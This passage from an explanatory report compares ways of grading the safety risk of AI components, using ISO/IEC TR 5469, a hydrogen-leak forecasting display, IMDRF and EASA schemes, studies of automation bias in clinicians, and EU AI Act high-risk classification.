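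| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model warns people who come near, so they trip a separate light curtain less often |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect it, because it is sufficiently separated and controlled | A model on another computer counts visits |

Assigning a level takes some judgement. ISO/IEC note that a diagnostic function's grade can change with its importance. If the lens report is the only way to discover that the camera can't see, wrongly reporting a clean lens is almost as dangerous as missing a person. Their example for level D is a sandbox or hypervisor, software that keeps programs on one computer from interfering with each other.

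### Technology classes

AI belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III, the standards are also insufficient, and no known additional methods reduce the risk enough.

The class depends largely on whether engineers can understand the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. According to ISO/IEC, a simple linear function whose parameters an engineer set by hand can be Class I. A trained model can also be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training. The parameters of a neural network are usually too complex to analyse and verify.

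In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, O'Brien (2025), who works for the safety certification company exida, explains why neural networks are harder to assess than ordinary software. With ordinary software, an assessor can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, check that tests have run every line, and test the building blocks separately. None of these techniques applies directly to a typical neural network, so the assessor depends much more on testing the model as a whole. The software around the network is easier to assess. ISO/IEC point out that the libraries that carry out the network's calculations can be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

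One of O'Brien's proposals shows what an additional method for Class II could look like. Engineers measure the model's failure rate λ(x) in each context x, then weight it by the probability p(x) of that context where the system will operate:

λ = Σ λ(x) · p(x)

Suppose the camera model misses one upright person in 10,000 and one crouching person in 100. If people crouch on 5% of visits, the model misses about 6 people in 10,000 overall. If a new task makes them crouch on 20% of visits, the same model misses about 21. The method works only for contexts that the engineers thought of and tested.

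The usage level and the class together lead to one of three results:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards can be applied | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

ISO/IEC say that the additional requirements for Class II depend on the usage level, but they do not list a fixed set for each level. In the table itself, the result changes only between C and D, where Class II no longer needs additional requirements and a Class III model becomes usable. Level D also allows the model to continue learning in use, while levels A1 to C allow it to learn only during development. A company therefore has a strong reason to argue for level D.

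KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, argues in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the draft scheme ignores the actual risk of the whole system and its application. The hazard grading from the previous section supplies that information, so the objection is much weaker if engineers use both the grading and the scheme. However, the table has no column for SIL or PL, so engineers have to work out for themselves what a combination such as SIL 3 at level A2 requires.

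KAN also notes that the technology class depends only on compliance with functional safety standards, which do not yet address AI. A model is in Class I if existing standards work for it, so the table's result for Class I, that existing standards can be applied, is partly circular.

### What the successor keeps

Public information on TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is incomplete. BSI's notice for Part 3 reports no change of scope, so the series still covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool. The biggest known change is that Part 1 adds requirements. The distinction between Class I and Class II seems likely to remain, because the consultation text for the next IEC 61508 also uses it.

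The future of the usage levels is less clear. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), a notice for a webinar in June, lists four concepts in the draft only by their abbreviations: SWTC, AUL, AISC and AIP. AUL may stand for "AI usage level", but the notice does not define it. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety applications, mentions an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could add detail to levels B1 and B2.

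The draft may also require more discipline from AI developers. In a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), the head of functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, says the working group is moving in that direction. His examples are requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that the concept is valid. He adds that some people would lightly regulate any function that reduces risk by less than SIL 1 requires. He is wary of this because developers can easily be satisfied with a trained system just because it behaves well in a demonstration.

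### Separating the AI from a conventional safeguard

A company can lower the usage level by changing the design. Suppose the builder of the robot cell puts a light curtain around the arm's reach, with its own controller and switch for the motor power. The camera model now only sounds a warning when someone approaches. It moves from level A1 to level C, and the curtain has to meet PL e instead. Engineers can assess the curtain by established methods, but the arm now stops whenever something breaks the beams, even if nobody is in danger.

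*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three ways to build protection around a model. The system can switch to a simpler conventional back-up, which may only stop the machine. A supervisor can keep the model's actions within limits, as a later section on testing explains. If engineers have neither a back-up nor known limits, they need several models whose outputs the system compares or combines.

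Using several models helps only if they fail in different situations. Two networks trained on the same images could both miss a crouching worker. Egawa and Mariani therefore suggest using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and types of AI. Even then, it is hard to show that the models' errors are independent, so a conventional back-up, where one exists, makes the safety argument much simpler.

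### The hydrogen-leak display

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) applies this kind of separation to ships that take on compressed hydrogen from shore. It addresses leaks in the enclosed space where the supply pipe meets the ship's tank. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, and it can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. At that concentration, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps.

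A shutdown is expensive, so the researchers want to show operators where the gas is heading in time for them to reduce the flow or switch on ventilation and avoid a shutdown. Existing sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed physical simulation takes hours.

When any sensor in their system reads above 0.9% hydrogen, seven small neural networks begin to estimate the leak rate from the readings. After ten seconds, the system keeps the average of their estimates as the leak rate for the rest of the leak. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a range of uncertainty, then forecasts the hydrogen concentration throughout the space, including places without sensors. The display recommends countermeasures when the forecast approaches 4%, but only the operator can start them.

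The researchers knew of no open dataset from a ship's tank connection space, so they used experiments in a 5.8-metre channel with one open end and 29 sensors. Hydrogen escaped at up to 1.27 grams per second. The data consist of 22 experiments and 10 simulations. Six of the simulations reproduce experiments, so there are 26 distinct leaks.

| Prediction | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Leak rate | 0.052 grams per second |
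| Hydrogen concentration, given the true leak rate | 1.76 percentage points |
| Hydrogen concentration, given the estimated leak rate | 2.49 percentage points |

The study's summary gives the error for the true leak rate, but in a real leak nobody knows that rate. The relevant average error is therefore 2.49 percentage points, which is large compared with the flammability limit of 4%. With an error that size, gas forecast at 2% could already be flammable. But the average does not show how accurate the forecasts are near the limit, because many of the test readings were far above it.

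The direction of the errors is more worrying, because the networks severely underestimated leaks above 1.0 gram per second, where there was little training data. This makes the forecast too low as well, so the display can understate the danger most when the leak is worst. Flehmig and colleagues give this as a reason the AI must remain advisory.

The uncertainty ranges offer some protection. The 95% ranges contained 99.0% of the measured concentrations, so they were wider than necessary. But this check covered only the Gaussian process and left out errors in the leak estimate. The ranges were also 12.8 percentage points wide on average, about three times the flammability limit. An operator who sees such a range near the limit learns little about whether the gas can burn.

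The design includes two further safeguards, an input check for faulty sensor data and a monitor for situations unlike the training data. Both still need to be implemented. The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept that is not ready for use on ships.

### Whether level D is justified

Flehmig and colleagues assign level D, based on their own interpretation of TR 5469. The technical separation supports this level, because the shutdown has its own conventional controller, sensors and valves, and the AI receives only copies of the sensor readings. If the AI crashes or gives a wrong forecast, the valves still close when the sensors detect 4%. ISO/IEC also place systems that help a human supervisor at level C or D, so operators' use of the display does not rule out level D.

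The display's purpose puts it at level C, even if operators never trust it too much. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often that system has to act. The researchers want operators to use the display to prevent leaks from reaching the shutdown threshold, so a display that works as intended would lower this rate.

The display can lower or raise the risk. Suppose, as in the earlier tank example, that leaks reach 4% once in ten years and the shutdown fails in one of 200 demands. A flammable leak without a shutdown then happens about once in 2,000 years. If the display helps operators halve the number of demands, this falls to once in 4,000 years. If operators rely on forecasts that are too low, delay ventilation and let twice as many leaks reach 4%, it rises to once in 1,000 years. The shutdown is equally reliable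 in all three cases.

Operators can also trigger the shutdown by hand, and a reassuring forecast may delay them. The delay matters most if gas collects where there is no sensor or if the sensors read too low. The AI cannot interfere with the automatic shutdown, but its display relies on the same sensor readings, so it cannot serve as an independent check when those readings are wrong.

Engineers can design the shutdown on the assumption that every leak reaches 4%, so that a bad display causes no more demands than they planned for. This sensible design rule supports level C, although a defender of level D could cite it. ISO/IEC's level C includes AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable.

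At level C, the developers would have to establish the model's technology class and, for Class II, meet additional requirements. Reasonable requirements would be more tests with large leaks, a working monitor and a trial with operators, which the study does not include. The model would not be allowed to learn during use. None of this would make the display impractical, so level C seems the better choice.

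### Medical software

Medical regulators look more directly at what people do with an output. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national authorities, published its framework *Software as a Medical Device* in 2014. It applies to software that is a medical device in its own right, and it combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the use of the information. Category IV has the highest impact on patients:

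| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software counts as treating or diagnosing if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It drives clinical management if it guides the next step, for example by identifying patients who need an urgent examination. It informs clinical management if it only adds background or lists options. A condition is critical when an accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health.

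The IMDRF's example for category IV is software that analyses brain images to guide treatment after an acute stroke. The doctor has to know quickly whether the cause is a blocked vessel or a bleed, because a drug that dissolves clots can make a bleed worse. Software that collected the published treatment options for the same patient would fall into category II.

The category also depends on who uses the software. If lay people use it for a serious condition without help from a specialist, the IMDRF treats the condition as critical, which raises the category by one. This makes sense because a lay user is less likely to recognise a wrong answer.

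The IMDRF's January 2025 revision, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, focuses on how manufacturers should describe their software and the ways it can contribute to harm. It also covers software that is part of a physical device. It gives assessors more information than the two ratings did, but it has no new version of this table, so manufacturers can no longer look up their software's risk category.

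### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its levels on how a person and an AI system share tasks and authority. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) has six:

| Level | Role of the AI | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a decision, for example by suggesting options | Full |
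| 2A | Decides and acts as the person directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, but the person can override it | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without the possibility of an override | None |

EASA calls level 2A cooperation and level 2B collaboration. In cooperation, the AI carries out agreed tasks to help the person reach their goal. In collaboration, the person and the AI share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and can change the plan together as events develop. Level 2B therefore requires much better communication between them.

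At a higher level, the developer must meet more objectives. EASA also considers how critical the AI component is, based on a separate assessment of what would happen if it failed. A system that only advises the pilot can therefore still need rigorous development if bad advice could contribute to a crash.

The detailed guidance in EASA's concept paper covers levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, the agency proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Industry groups are writing a separate standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and approving such systems. Publication was planned for the end of 2026, according to ELISA's slides.

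### Whether advice is less risky than action

The three schemes would classify the hydrogen display very differently. Its developers put it at the lowest level of TR 5469. In the IMDRF's table, a comparable medical product would probably be in category III, the second highest, because it guides the next step in a life-threatening situation. Under EASA's definitions, the display would be level 1B, and the consequences of wrong advice would be assessed separately.

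TR 5469's table does not set lighter requirements for an AI just because it only gives advice. Levels A1 and A2 differ in whether the AI can decide automatically, but both lead to the same three results. The requirements become lighter only when the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it. ISO/IEC also warn that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk sufficiently and can add new risks. They give the example of a driver who does not understand why an autonomous car is going so slowly and takes control, unaware of black ice on the road.

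The IMDRF puts advice in a lower risk category because a doctor can weigh the output against other information before acting. For a critical condition, software that informs is two categories below software that diagnoses. But diagnosis, which is also only information, counts the same as treatment. The category depends on how directly action follows from the output, which can be hard to judge from a manufacturer's description. Two products could show the same warning, one "to diagnose" and the other "to inform", and busy doctors might respond to both in the same way.

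EASA reduces the requirements when the person keeps authority, but it does not assume that a failure then does less damage. This is more convincing than treating the risk itself as lower, because a pilot may have full authority to reject a suggestion but lack the time or independent information to do so.

A separate safeguard is the best reason for a lower grade, because engineers can test the safeguard without predicting how people will behave. The IMDRF and EASA rely on reasons that hold only if people notice and reject bad advice, and experiments on over-reliance have tested whether they do. Until a company has evidence that its own users notice and reject bad advice, it should grade the advice as if they will follow it.

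## Whether a human check lowers the risk

A company that has a person review an AI's output before anyone acts on it may argue that this justifies a lower risk grade. It does so only if the reviewer catches enough of the AI's errors. Reviewers may not, mainly because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Researchers have measured the effect, mostly in medicine, by recording what people do when the AI's advice is wrong.

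### The arithmetic of a second check

Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and m the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. The share of all cases in which a wrong output gets through is then

p = e · m

If the AI errs in 1% of cases and the reviewer misses 10% of those errors, errors get through in 0.1% of cases. This tenfold reduction corresponds to a full step on the SIL scale. If the reviewer instead follows the AI in 80% of its errors, they get through in 0.8% of cases, a reduction of only a fifth, which is negligible on that scale.

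The value of m has to come from cases in which the AI is wrong. A company is more likely to know how often its reviewers err in general, but it can use that figure only if reviewer errors are independent of AI errors, meaning that reviewers are no more likely to err when the AI does. Independence can fail because some cases are hard for both the AI and the reviewer, or because the AI's answer influences the reviewer's.

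*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates the problem of hard cases with an invented hospital that compares a clinician and a language model on 1,000 cases. The clinician decides before seeing the model's answer.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 84.5% | 8.0% |
| Model wrong | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of all cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the table both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. When the model is wrong, the clinician is also wrong 20% of the time. A hospital that used the overall 9.5% for m would therefore underestimate by about half how many of the model's errors the clinician would miss.

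Software engineers have encountered the same problem. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through one million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

A reviewer can also add errors by overruling correct outputs. If r is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules, the total becomes

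p = e · m + (1 − e) · r

With e at 1%, m at 10% and r at 1%, the total is 1.09%, slightly worse than the AI's 1% without a reviewer. This could happen in practice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. If a machine can safely stop, a needless intervention only causes a delay. A needless intervention matters more for a drug dose, because too much and too little can both do harm.

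### What people do with wrong advice

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. They chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with an AI model that scored the likelihood of each disease. In three of those six cases, the researchers included scores that they had flagged as harmful. One group saw all the scores. For the other group, the system hid the flagged scores and showed a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician.

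The results below cover only the flagged scores. About 11% of these were correct, because the researchers wanted to imitate an imperfect filter.

| Setting | Correct decisions | Patients treated without need | Patients left without needed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Flagged scores shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Flagged scores hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Each decision was whether to treat a disease, so a clinician who decided wrongly had usually done what the AI suggested. With the scores on screen, clinicians failed to catch roughly half of the AI's errors. They were wrong 38% of the time without AI, so even a reviewer not influenced by it would have had a miss rate far above the 10% in the first calculation.

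Hiding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back down to about the level without AI, but clinicians still left more patients without needed treatment than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have read the missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. A company that designs its AI to pass difficult cases to a person therefore cannot assume that the person will decide as well as they would have alone.

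Wrong advice lowered accuracy somewhat less among clinicians with more training or experience with such tools, though the study was too small to test these differences statistically. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, and by 10 points among physicians. It fell by 12 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 9 points among those who had.

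The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The pessimistic 80% in the second calculation is therefore realistic for some reviewers.

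In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied time pressure by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a working model that made substantial errors on about half of the images.

The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so an error matters most when it puts a sample on the wrong side of that threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold, which corrected 29 assessments and made 38 wrong.

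Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of 7%. This rate is much lower than m would be, because the 560 include all the cases where the AI was right. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 may also be ordinary variation between two readings.

There were 19 of these harmful switches in each half of the experiment, but the countdown raised their mean error from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. Under time pressure, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. Those with more years in the field relied less on the AI.

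### Explanations and training

Showing the reasons for an output should help a reviewer judge it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, so overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

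In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The citations may not have caused this difference, because physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. All the physicians recorded an answer before seeing CORA's, so that precaution is not enough to stop people from abandoning a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

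*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Teaching people about AI errors also has limits. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered correct advice scored 84.9%, while those offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Since the second average includes three cases with correct advice, the loss on the other three was probably about twice the overall gap of 11.6 points.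 The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none.

### Why better results with AI do not settle the question

Many studies find that people do better with AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists assessed 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7% and cut the median time per diagnosis by 18.3%.

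An average like this can hide a weak human check. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases and raises a doctor's accuracy by 10 percentage points in those cases, but lowers it by 20 points in the other 5%. The average gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 points, the same as in the pathology trial. Such a gain is a good reason to give doctors the AI, but a lower risk grade requires evidence that they catch its errors.

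Agreement among the pathologists also rose, from 0.55 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But if a hospital has a second pathologist check the first, and both see the same AI output, the second check is probably less independent.

The experiments also differ from practice in how often the AI fails. In the mammography study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan who received bad advice got it in half of their cases. A reviewer of an AI that errs in 1% of cases will see about a hundred outputs for each error, and may well stop looking closely. A more accurate model lowers e but could therefore raise m. But doctors may take more care with real patients than in an online survey, so experimental figures are only a starting point for estimating m.

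### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its outputs correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure.

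Human oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and can specify others for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers who have the competence, training and authority they need. These duties were postponed and now apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch. A provider could add a stop button and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether reviewers catch one error in ten or nine in ten. The article does not say how to measure effectiveness, though one could argue that "effective" oversight requires evidence of how many errors reviewers catch.

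The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain uses in critical infrastructure. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and human oversight is a duty that follows from it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026), a legal commentary, sums this up by saying there is no human-in-the-loop exemption.

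A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a limited task, such as preparing material for an assessment. The person's role can help show that the AI's task is limited, but adding a reviewer is not enough. According to the European Commission, an AI that gives an operator general background may count as preparatory, but one that evaluates a specific case or recommends what to do in it does not. The hydrogen display from the previous section estimates the size of a particular leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so it would probably not qualify for the exemption if its use were on the list. The exemption does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product.

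The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines' approach is sensible, because a provider can promise a human reviewer much more easily than it can show that the reviewer catches errors. ISO 26262 is less strict with car makers, who may assign a lower ASIL if they expect most drivers to avoid the harm.

### When a reviewer deserves credit

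Whatever the legal category, a company should count the reviewer in its own risk calculation only if the reviewer has enough time, information that does not come from the AI, and the authority to stop the action, and if the company has measured how often the reviewer catches errors.

Many direct controls fail because the person has too little time to act. Suppose a supervisor watches the illustrative robot cell and needs 1.5 seconds to notice that the model has missed someone and press the stop button. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time, before the arm begins to stop. The supervisor therefore shouldn't be counted as lowering the risk, however attentive they are. A human check is more likely to help in the hydrogen system, because its operators have minutes to decide.

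Independent information is harder to provide there, because the AI and the operators rely on the same hydrogen sensors. Flehmig and colleagues assume a control room in which operators also see camera images, tank pressure and tank temperature. Cameras are of little use because hydrogen is colourless. A large leak might show up in the pressure readings, but operators would need to know what pattern to look for, and small leaks might not show up at all.

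A second opinion from other models can help where no separate measurement exists. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's overall benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The rating would not warn physicians about errors in any case that misled all the models.

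The order in which the clinician and the model answer also affects how well one can check the other. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's output. They also cite an analysis of 58 cases in which the model gave its answer either before or after the clinician. When the model answered second, it reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A model that has been given the clinician's answer is therefore a poor check on it. The safest arrangement, which Amoei and colleagues propose, is for the clinician and the model to answer separately and for an independent second clinician to settle any disagreement.

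An operator needs a practical way to stop the system as well as the formal authority to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An operator who must telephone a manager, or justify every unnecessary shutdown, faces a similar obstacle. The deployer can reduce it by making it as easy to stop an action as to approve it, and by not penalising reasonable false alarms.

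A company can measure the catch rate by mixing known AI errors into realistic cases and counting how many its reviewers catch when they can see the AI's output. Suppose it wants to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss no more than 10% of errors. Reviewers with a true miss rate of 10% would have just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 out of 29 errors. So the company needs at least 29 errors if its reviewers miss none, and 46 if they miss one. If it waited for natural errors instead, an AI with a 1% error rate would take about 2,900 cases to make 29.

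Amoei and colleagues suggest a stricter test for hospitals. For example, a hospital might reject a model if the model and the clinicians are wrong on the same case more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. This test needs a lot of data. At the error rates in their example, a model and clinicians with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. For a risk grade, the reviewer's measured miss rate is enough, because a reviewer who reliably catches 80% of the AI's errors is useful even if they would catch 90% were their errors independent of the AI's.

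The company can then use the upper end of the plausible range for m in the calculation. If reviewers miss half of the errors, as the clinicians roughly did when the screen showed wrong advice, the risk halves. That is worthwhile, but much less than the factor of ten that separates one SIL from the next. The measured value of m applies only to the reviewers, workload and version of the AI that the company tested, so the company has to repeat the measurement after any significant change.

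## When EU law treats a system as high-risk

Unlike integrity levels, which form a scale, the EU AI Act sets a threshold. A system's provider and deployer have a long list of duties only if the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk, but only the high-risk level matters much for machines. The level above it consists of banned practices such as social scoring, and the two below it carry light duties or none.

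A provider can work through the test in three steps:

1. Is the AI system a product under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product?
2. Does that law require an outside body to assess the product before sale?
3. If either answer is no, does Annex III list the system's use?

The system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if the answers in the first two steps are both yes. It is high-risk under Article 6(2) if the answer in the third step is yes, unless the narrow exemption for limited tasks applies.

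Only AI systems can be high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act defines them as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A light curtain that follows a fixed rule is outside the Act, even if it protects the same people as an AI model that uses a camera.

The provider classifies its own system, and national authorities supervise the result. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, technical documentation and advertising. According to the European Commission, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not prevent a high-risk classification if the provider's sales material promotes those uses.

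The Commission published draft guidelines on the test on 19 May 2026. It extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists no adoption among the official developments up to 24 November. The draft quotes a definition that EU legislators amended in July, so the Commission will have to update the draft.

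### Purpose and consequence

Under Article 3(14), something is a safety component if it either fulfils a safety function or endangers the health and safety of people or property when it fails or malfunctions. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added that a component fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.

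According to the European Commission, the purpose ground covers not only emergency stops but also AI that detects wear in safety-related parts and AI that supervises another safety system. In the example robot cell, the model that reports a dirty camera lens would therefore be a safety component, like the model that stops the arm.

Under the consequence ground, a provider cannot avoid the Act by describing its product as a convenience. In the draft, failure includes missed detections, false alarms, late outputs and performance drift, so it covers output insufficiencies as well as faults. The main evidence of purpose is the provider's own documents, while the evidence of consequence is the system's architecture and the effects of its failure modes.

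The July amendments also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of them about safety components. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), such a system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. According to the recitals, the old definition was unclear and could have made too many systems high-risk.

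Article 6(1b) does not mention property, although Article 3(14) does. Suppose an AI system saves energy in pressure equipment in a locked, empty building, and a failure could wreck the building but hurt nobody. The system seems to be a safety component under Article 3(14). Article 6(1a) may exclude it as an optimiser, and Article 6(1b) would not reverse that exclusion. A provider could therefore argue that the system is excluded. An authority could reply that an aspect of a product that can destroy a building is not "non-safety related". The authority's argument is more convincing, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

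### Four draft examples

The European Commission applies the two grounds to products whose providers might not think of them as safety equipment:

| AI system | Intended purpose | Possible result of a failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion optimiser in a household gas appliance | Efficiency | Carbon monoxide, explosion or fire | Yes, if the appliance's design allows this |
| Heating scheduler | Lower energy use | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
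| Lane assistance in a car | A better driving experience | Unexpected steering and a collision | Yes, on consequence |
| Targeting system for a crop sprayer | Less use of chemicals | Chemicals sprayed near people | Yes, on consequence |

The amendments do not seem to change any of these results. Article 6(1b) applies to the combustion optimiser because carbon monoxide can kill, even though Article 6(1a) might appear to exclude the optimiser because it improves performance.

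The condition about the appliance's design matters if a conventional valve keeps the mixture of gas and air within safe limits, whatever the AI outputs. A wrong output then only wastes gas, so the optimiser is no longer a safety component. The same kind of separation lowers the usage level in TR 5469. But neither the amended definition nor the draft specifies how reliable the valve must be. If it fails in one of 200 demands, like the tank protection in an earlier example, someone still has to decide whether that is good enough, and an engineer can use SIL to do so.

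The classification can also change after sale. If an installer modifies the heating scheduler to control the burner, and this makes it high-risk, the installer can take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

### When a product needs outside assessment

Before selling a regulated product in the EU, a manufacturer must show that the product meets the relevant law, a process called conformity assessment. Manufacturers can usually assess simple, low-risk products themselves. For other products, a notified body checks the design, the production or both. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this task. The AI Act relies on the existing product laws to determine which procedure applies.

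Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission argues that such a product still meets the second condition, because the manufacturer's choice of procedure should not decide how risky the AI is. An AI system can therefore be high-risk even if no outside body examines it. EU legislators took the same position for toys, and the July amendments confirm that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body.

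Law firms have read the draft differently. Osborne Clarke calls the draft's interpretation of the conformity assessment condition expansive and expects it to bring in substantially more systems. William Fry writes that the Commission resisted pressure to read the high-risk category expansively. Both can be right, because the draft is broad on which products need outside assessment, but under it an AI component does not become high-risk just because it is inside a regulated product.

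Under a new Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the condition if it needs outside assessment only because of risks that do not affect health or safety, such as some radio interference.

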